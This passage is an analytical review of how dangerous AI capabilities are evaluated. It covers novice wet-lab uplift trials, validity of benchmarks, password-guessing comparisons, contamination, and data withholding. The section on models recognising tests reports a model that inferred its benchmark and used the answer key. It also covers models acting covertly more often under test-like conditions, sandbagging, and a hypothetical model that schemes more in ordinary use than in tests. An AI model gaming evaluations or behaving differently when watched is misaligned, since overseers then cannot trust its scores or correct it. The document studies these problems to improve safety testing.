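Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more success in the laboratory. The first is that experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Written tests also leave out tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually gain by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

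Their second explanation is poor elicitation. In the AI group, 40 percent of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong, and some participants hardly used the models. But those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use by itself would probably not have closed the gap. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

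*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) points to a third cause, wrong advice from the models. This later analysis, done for SecureBio and RAND, used the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It looked closely at choosing materials, a step of the DNA task that participants could complete entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct materials. But many of them had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people made their last attempt with materials and a method that could have worked.

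Of those 29 people, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The same 12 are only 21 percent of the original 56, so the practical work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. But 41 percent may be too high an estimate for novices in general, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the practical work even with the right plan.

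This step is also the closest thing in the trial to an unseen target for the models. The researchers put together the set of materials themselves, so the models presumably had no published answer to recall. The researchers chose the models partly for their high scores on a benchmark of similar DNA problems, and the failures could mean that those scores reflected familiarity with the benchmark's questions. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts, which is enough to explain at least some of the failures. Giving the same models the trial's problem in an expert's words would help separate the two explanations.

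The distinction matters for safety because better models can correct wrong advice but may not be able to supply practical skill through a chat window. If lack of skill is the main obstacle, it might protect against misuse for some time. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that relying on laboratory inexperience is a weak security strategy. This view rests on the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not on a controlled trial. The new analysis of the DNA task partly supports it by showing that some failures once attributed to a lack of practical skill began with a bad plan.

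### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think novice trials study the wrong people, because past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence researcher. People with some training can ask better questions and are more likely to notice bad advice, so they may benefit from a new model well before novices do. In that case, a novice trial would give a late warning.

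The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If a country has a thousand novices for every expert, and the same share of each group wants to cause harm, experts pose the greater total danger only if each is more than a thousand times as likely to succeed. But the risk a new model adds depends on how much it changes people's chances of success. If novices almost always fail with or without AI, the added risk could be small despite their numbers.

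It is also uncertain whether experts gain more from AI than novices do. Models already beat experts on some written tests, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices tended to do better when they deferred to the model. An expert who overrules good advice could lose part of the benefit. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience did not clearly change how much AI helped with growing cells (P = 0.27), but nearly all the participants were beginners, so the result provides little evidence about experts.

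Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, agrees that expert trials are needed. In a post for METR, he notes that the trial covers only one kind of threat, an untrained person attempting laboratory work. He expects trials of expert teams working on new designs to be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs closer oversight. Experts also vary much more than novices do. One solution is to have each expert do matched tasks with and without AI, as the ten novices in the written study did.

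Novice trials are still useful for decisions about novices. Some companies' safety frameworks set a threshold at meaningful help for people without training, which these trials test directly. But it is misleading to treat low novice uplift as evidence that a model is safe whoever uses it.

### Separating recall from skill

Published studies limit the role of recall in several ways. Zhang and colleagues used mostly questions whose answers were not public, and their internet-only group showed what people could find without AI. Hong and colleagues judged physical samples, which nobody can produce just by reciting text. None of these methods shows whether the AI's advice came from memory or from reasoning, because a model can recall a published technique and apply it to a new question.

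The paper given to both groups for Long-Form Virology suggests a more direct test. Researchers could give the key source to a random half of the people with AI and a random half of those without it, then compare the two uplifts:

uplift from finding the source = uplift without the source − uplift with the source

If everyone had the source, any remaining uplift would have to come from something else, such as help understanding or applying it. None of the three studies made this comparison.

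A test can also use unpublished results, as OpenAI did in one described in its safety report on GPT-6.2 (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The company collected 21 unpublished results from experiments that seven academics had run in 2025 or 2026, and asked its models to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. The models could not have learned the results from a published paper. But the test is very small, and it measures what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a person.

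Many biology benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which tend to be clearer than what people see in a laboratory. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. These tasks bring a written test closer to laboratory work, but they still don't require the model to guide a novice through a failed experiment.

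### Trials with newer models

All three uplift studies used models that are now more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the trial's transcripts, and they think future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but correct advice in a transcript does not guarantee success in a laboratory. The estimate of modest uplift applies to the models and users of mid-2025 and is poor evidence about GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

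It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. Righetti counts four leading models released during the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up and run. He suggests running large trials about every six months and using them to check how well quicker benchmarks predict laboratory results. Active Site plans to repeat its trial. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a separate project that will examine how closely AI benchmark scores track real laboratory capability.

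A repeat with the same tasks would have a clear baseline, since researchers now know that about 7 percent of such novices complete the core workflow with the internet alone. Detecting a small or moderate effect would require many more participants or somewhat easier tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about a much larger effect. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would expect a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as likely.

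## What success or failure on an unseen target shows

A score measures how particular people or models did on particular tasks. A company that uses the score to decide whether to release a model has to infer how other people would do on other targets. Psychologists have studied such inferences since at least the 1950s under the name of validity, and AI evaluators have begun to adopt their terms.

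### Four kinds of validity

Validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. A conclusion needs more support the further it goes beyond the tasks in the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the system can answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

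Evaluators can directly measure a *criterion*, such as accuracy on textbook questions, but they can only infer a *construct*, an abstract quality such as reasoning ability. The table gives four kinds of validity and an example of how each can fail.

| Validity | Question | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Does the test measure the ability its designers had in mind? | An agent finds a flag that the organisers left exposed, so its score reflects searching more than hacking |
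| Content | Does the test cover every important part of that ability? | A mathematics exam without calculators uses only convenient numbers, so it leaves out harder arithmetic |
| Criterion | Do the scores predict, or agree with, an accepted standard? | PassGPT beats PassFlow in same-source tests but guesses fewer passwords across cultures |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | FLA, trained on RockYou, guesses 60 percent of RockYou passwords but only 17 percent of 000webhost ones |

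*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people use AI, describes two main threats to construct validity. A test may leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant. Memorized answers are an irrelevant influence because they make a test easier for a model without giving it the skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* similarly notes that in uplift studies, AI can raise people's scores by making their answers longer or more fluent, even if the people are no better at the task.

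Many benchmark designers don't check for these problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the source of the calculator example, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, and 31 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, so the figures may not hold for dangerous capability evaluations.

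### Checking against the real thing

Password researchers have an unusually good criterion, because an attacker succeeds when a guess equals someone's password, and a leaked list contains passwords that people really used. This lets researchers check how well same-source scores predict success on other sites. In the benchmark by Corrias and colleagues, the same-source ranking of FLA, PassGPT and PassFlow held across English-language communities but not across cultures. The leaks are old, so they are an imperfect guide to current passwords, but the task is still the one a real attacker faces.

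Catastrophic misuse mostly has no such criterion. Nobody can observe whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI, as Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out. Evaluators can only test something related, such as whether a model helps a person pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. Past attacks are too few and too different to show which exam scores predict success.

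In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle when studying a different danger, that developers might become unable to steer an AI system. They rated 19 studies for construct, content and external validity but not criterion validity, because the field has no accepted standard to compare the results with.

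Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because evaluators can test agents on real flaws in real software, as Heldt and colleagues did, and investigators can study real break-ins. In biology, evaluators can check written tests against laboratory trials such as Active Site's, but growing a low-risk virus is still only a stand-in for the harm they worry about.

Without a criterion, evaluators have to argue for each step from test to danger. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the steps for cyberattacks. Developers first describe a risk by specifying the attacker, the method and the target. They then choose proxy tasks that should reveal the necessary skill, and measure the system on those tasks. They have to explain why the proxies indicate real-world skill and why the measurements are good enough to show that the system lacks it. Fresh test items improve the measurements,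 but they don't help if the proxy is the wrong task.

### The argument for distinct targets

The case for cross-distribution tests can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety decisions concern real targets.
2. Same-source scores can mislead people about real targets.
3. A distinct target reduces the effect of overlap.
4. Safety decisions should therefore rest on tests with distinct targets.

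The first premise is true but incomplete, because a decision about risk also depends on how often people would misuse a capability and how much damage they would do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, use phishing as an example. Language models could write convincing phishing e-mails by the end of 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. Writing the e-mails may not have been what limited the attackers. Some scammers may prefer unconvincing e-mails, because only the most gullible people reply to them. If so, how convincing an e-mail is was the wrong proxy for risk, and testing the e-mails on new recipients would not have fixed that. The 2023 figures show that success on a realistic target is only one part of a risk assessment, though they don't show how attackers use current models.

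Passwords and hacking contests both give the second premise good support. In the contests, the agents tested by Lee and colleagues succeeded at less than half the rate on live challenges that they did on old ones. How badly a same-source score misleads depends on what someone wants to learn from it. The best-studied case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that was long the main test of image recognition. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers collected new photographs by the original method and tested existing models on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) reports that the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse but that their ranking barely changed. It concludes that ImageNet scores are a good guide to which model is better at classifying images, but not to how accurate it will be elsewhere.

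A drop of that size is more likely to come from small differences in how the old and new photographs were selected than from researchers gradually tuning their models to the old ones. If such tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost at least as much as earlier ones, but they lost less. On an easier version of the new set, with five guesses per photograph, the eleven models with the best original scores lost less than one percentage point, and none moved more than one place in the ranking.

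The stable ranking is of limited use for safety decisions. It can help a company compare two models, but checking whether one model has crossed a danger threshold requires knowing that model's actual level of ability. Rankings also don't always hold, as PassGPT and PassFlow show.

The third premise is usually true. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model on exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic. Accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on those puzzles and by 6.5 points on the other half. On the programming benchmark MBPP, the gains were 17 and 9 points. Holding out items from the same benchmark therefore removed only about half of the inflation. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't rise, which suggests that using a distinct target removes more of the inflation. The evidence is weaker for ZebraLogic, because the related benchmark contained science questions instead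 of logic puzzles.

A target can also be distinct without being unseen, if a language model trained on much of the web has already learned from it.

The conclusion is too strong. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison between the argument from score to decision and a bridge, where one failed span can bring down the whole structure. Testing on a distinct target strengthens only some steps in that argument. Evaluators still need a baseline to show how hard the target is, a suitable proxy task, and a reason for acting at one score rather than another. Safety decisions should draw on tests on distinct targets, but should not rest on them alone.

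### When remembered knowledge is the danger

Removing overlap can make a model look safer than it is. A method is just as useful to an attacker whether the model worked it out or remembered it from a published paper. Many real networks run software with publicly known flaws, and a model that has memorized how those flaws work could be very useful for attacking them. An evaluation that used only new flaws would miss this danger.

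The best reply is to match the test's overlap to the real target's instead of removing all of it. If the question is how many LinkedIn passwords PassGAN would guess, the right answer is its score on the actual list, 24.2 percent. Its score without overlap is slightly too low, and a score with as much overlap as on RockYou would be much too high.

If a language model saw an evaluation's answer key in training, it has an advantage it would not have against a real target. General knowledge of common software would be just as useful outside the test, so evaluators have no reason to exclude it. Nobody can measure how much a model's training data overlaps with a future target, but evaluators can partly get around this by reporting separate scores for tasks with and without published solutions. Readers can then give more weight to whichever set is more like the target they are worried about.

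### One target, or a stand-in

Testing on one target doesn't show how much results vary between targets. When trained on RockYou, FLA guessed nearly twice as large a share of LinkedIn passwords as of 000webhost passwords, a difference that a researcher testing only one of the two sites would have missed. An average over several targets can also be misleading, because many attackers can choose whom to attack and will look for the weakest target.

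The obvious remedy is to test on several varied targets, but this takes a lot of resources. AISI's hardest cyber range alone took five months to build. Evaluators who can test on only a few targets should at least choose ones that differ in ways that matter, such as how well they are defended, and report the results separately. Convenience is a poor basis for the choice, but Bean and colleagues found that 12 percent of benchmarks drew their items solely from data that was easy to get.

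The most realistic targets are often unlawful or too dangerous to use. Breaking into a company's network without permission is a crime in most countries, and no responsible laboratory would let novices try to make a dangerous pathogen. Uuk and colleagues found that none of their 19 studies had high external validity. They think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous abilities.

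Simulated networks and harmless viruses avoid the danger but are less realistic. A stand-in can still be informative if evaluators know whether it is easier or harder than the real target. If a model fails on a network with no defenders, it would probably also fail on a similar network that has them. If it succeeds on a stand-in that is harder than most real targets, that is strong evidence of danger. A stand-in is least useful when it differs from the real target in so many ways that nobody can tell which is harder.

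### Secret tests and outside checks

An unseen target usually has to stay secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the tasks were fair, whether the grading worked or whether the evaluator left out inconvenient results. Outside reviewers can find faults in a public benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Pro, but models can also learn its answers.

A small number of outside reviewers can check a secret test without making it public, though everyone else would still have to trust them. Charnock and colleagues describe safeguards from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements, document rooms on a company's premises and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They argue that outsiders could verify a company's results much better if they knew its methods, for example whether it had tested a specially fine-tuned version of the model.

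Evaluators can also publish tasks once they have stopped using them. If they publish a hash of the whole test before using it, anyone can later compute the hash of the released test and check that it matches. A match shows that the test hasn't been altered, but not that it was a good test.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike PassGAN, which makes the same guesses whether a researcher or a criminal runs it, a language model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, took BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model noticed that the questions were unusually specific, inferred which benchmark they came from, and found and used the answer key.

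Models may recognize tests more often than their written output suggests. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26 percent of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16 percent of a set of destructive coding tasks, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. Those conversations probably differed from the coding tasks in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being tested. Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does, but there is direct evidence that it can. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested.

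Recognition can push a score in either direction. A model that finds the answer key scores too high, and a model that deliberately performs badly, known as sandbagging, scores too low. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose measuring the difference:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like ordinary use

In their invented example, a company considers a model acceptable if it schemes in at most 10 percent of cases. The model schemes in 5 percent of tests, so it appears to pass. But if the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25 percent of cases in ordinary use. Running the same test more often would not reveal this, because every run has the same test-like conditions.

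A model may still suspect that an unseen target is a test. To check whether this affects its behavior, evaluators can give it the same task in two settings, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the results. This is difficult for tasks that exist only as tests, because they have no ordinary version to copy. Suspicion of a test is less of a problem for conclusions about what a model can do than for conclusions about how often it does something. If an agent breaks into an unseen network, it has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it suspected a test.

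### Why success is stronger evidence than failure

Success on an unseen target is strong evidence of a capability on that target, provided the agent didn't take a shortcut. Failure may mean that the model lacks the capability, but it may also mean that the evaluators elicited the capability badly, chose an unusually hard target, allowed too few attempts or had bad luck.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of one class of software flaws in an early test. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 percent on the first try and all of them with several tries.

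The asymmetry can be worked out with some invented numbers. Suppose evaluators think there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous capability. A model with the capability would pass their test 60 percent of the time, because the setup is weak. A model without it would pass 2 percent of the time, through luck or faulty grading. The chance that the model has the capability is then:

- after a pass: (0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.97
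- after a failure: (0.5 × 0.40) ÷ (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.29

The pass makes it nearly certain that the model has the capability, but the failure still leaves a chance of almost one in three that it does. These probabilities depend on the quality of the test, as the table shows.

| Test | Capable model passes | Incapable model passes | Chance of capability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
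| Weak setup | 60% | 2% | 97% | 29% |
| Strong setup | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |
| Weak setup, lax grading | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

A failure is also good evidence if the setup is strong, but evaluators rarely know how often a capable model would pass their test. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of bad luck, but they don't fix a bad setup, which affects every attempt. Luck can still leave a lot of doubt, since a model that fails ten out of ten independent attempts could have a true success rate as high as 26 percent (the upper 95 percent confidence limit).

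This is a problem for companies, because a safety case usually needs to show that a model can't do something. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. This is sensible, but nobody knows how large the margin should be. For example, a margin that doubled GPT-4 Turbo's early score would have given 10 percent, far below what the model could do.

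Failure is easier to interpret when the concern is misuse, because evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker could, rather than find everything it can do. If skilled evaluators with good tools and no safeguards fail repeatedly, an amateur with less skill and worse tools will probably fail too. The argument is weaker for attackers with a government's resources, and it no longer holds if someone later publishes a better harness that amateurs can use.

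One clear success doesn't show how often the model would succeed against other targets, but it may be enough to justify safety precautions. Those precautions should rarely be removed because of a single failure.

### Withholding hazardous data

Some researchers want to prevent dangerous capabilities by keeping certain data out of training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposes that governments restrict access to a narrow set of new data about pathogens. The proposal has five levels, with stricter controls as the expected danger rises. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.

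The proposal assumes that a model should do badly on tasks that depend on a kind of data it hasn't learned from. Some early evidence supports this. The developers of two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain data on viruses out of training, and the models did worse on tests related to that data.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge the main caveat, that the framework "would require revision" if biology models can generalize well enough from large amounts of more limited data. They present their levels as hypotheses and call for systematic experiments that include or exclude particular datasets and measure the effect.

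In password terms, such an experiment measures transfer loss, and a policy of withholding data is meant to make that loss as large as possible. Password results suggest that the benefit of withholding could vary widely. FLA lost 13 percent of its match rate on LinkedIn but 46 percent on 000webhost when it was trained on passwords from RockYou instead of the target site. Withholding a site's passwords would therefore have protected LinkedIn's users only a little and 000webhost's users much more, but it would not have made either group safe.

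Biological data may behave differently from passwords, so researchers can't use these numbers to predict how well the proposal would work. But the numbers are a reason to measure the effect for each kind of data instead of assuming it. Researchers can do this with harmless data of a similar type, since training a reference model on the hazardous data would create the danger they want to avoid. If a model trained without the data scores low, it may lack the capability, or the test may have been too weak to reveal it.

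### Where the password analogy fails

A password guess costs almost nothing. PassGAN generated 50 billion of them, enough for Hitaj and colleagues to track its score over a wide range of numbers of guesses. An AI agent's attempt at Zero Energy typically cost hundreds of dollars, and the Active Site trial cost nearly $2 million. AI evaluators therefore work with far fewer attempts and much wider margins of error, and they often can't tell whether a score would have kept rising.

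A password guess either matches the password exactly or doesn't, so a researcher who sees a low match rate can at least rule out faulty marking. Graders of AI tasks have to decide whether a program works, whether a repair removed the flaw or whether a novice's sample is good enough, and they can be wrong. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro is broken, a problem that password lists don't have.

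Password researchers also have many targets. Parish and colleagues tested every pairing of six leaks, and *KAPG* drew on twelve. Researchers can reuse a leak for years, as long as they keep it out of the training data. AI evaluators have fewer targets. AISI reported on three cyber ranges in 2026, and an unseen challenge may stop being unseen as soon as someone publishes a solution. With so few targets, evaluators can seldom tell whether a failure comes from an unusual target or a general weakness in the model.

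Most password-guessing programs, once started, guess without human help until they reach their limit. The professional crackers studied by Ur and colleagues are an exception, since one of them improved the results by revising the rules partway through. With a chatbot, the results depend on the user throughout. On most of the written tests used by Zhang and colleagues, models scored higher alone than novices did with their help. A model's score alone on an unseen target can therefore be a poor estimate of what a person would achieve with its help, and no comparison between password lists can show how large the difference will be.
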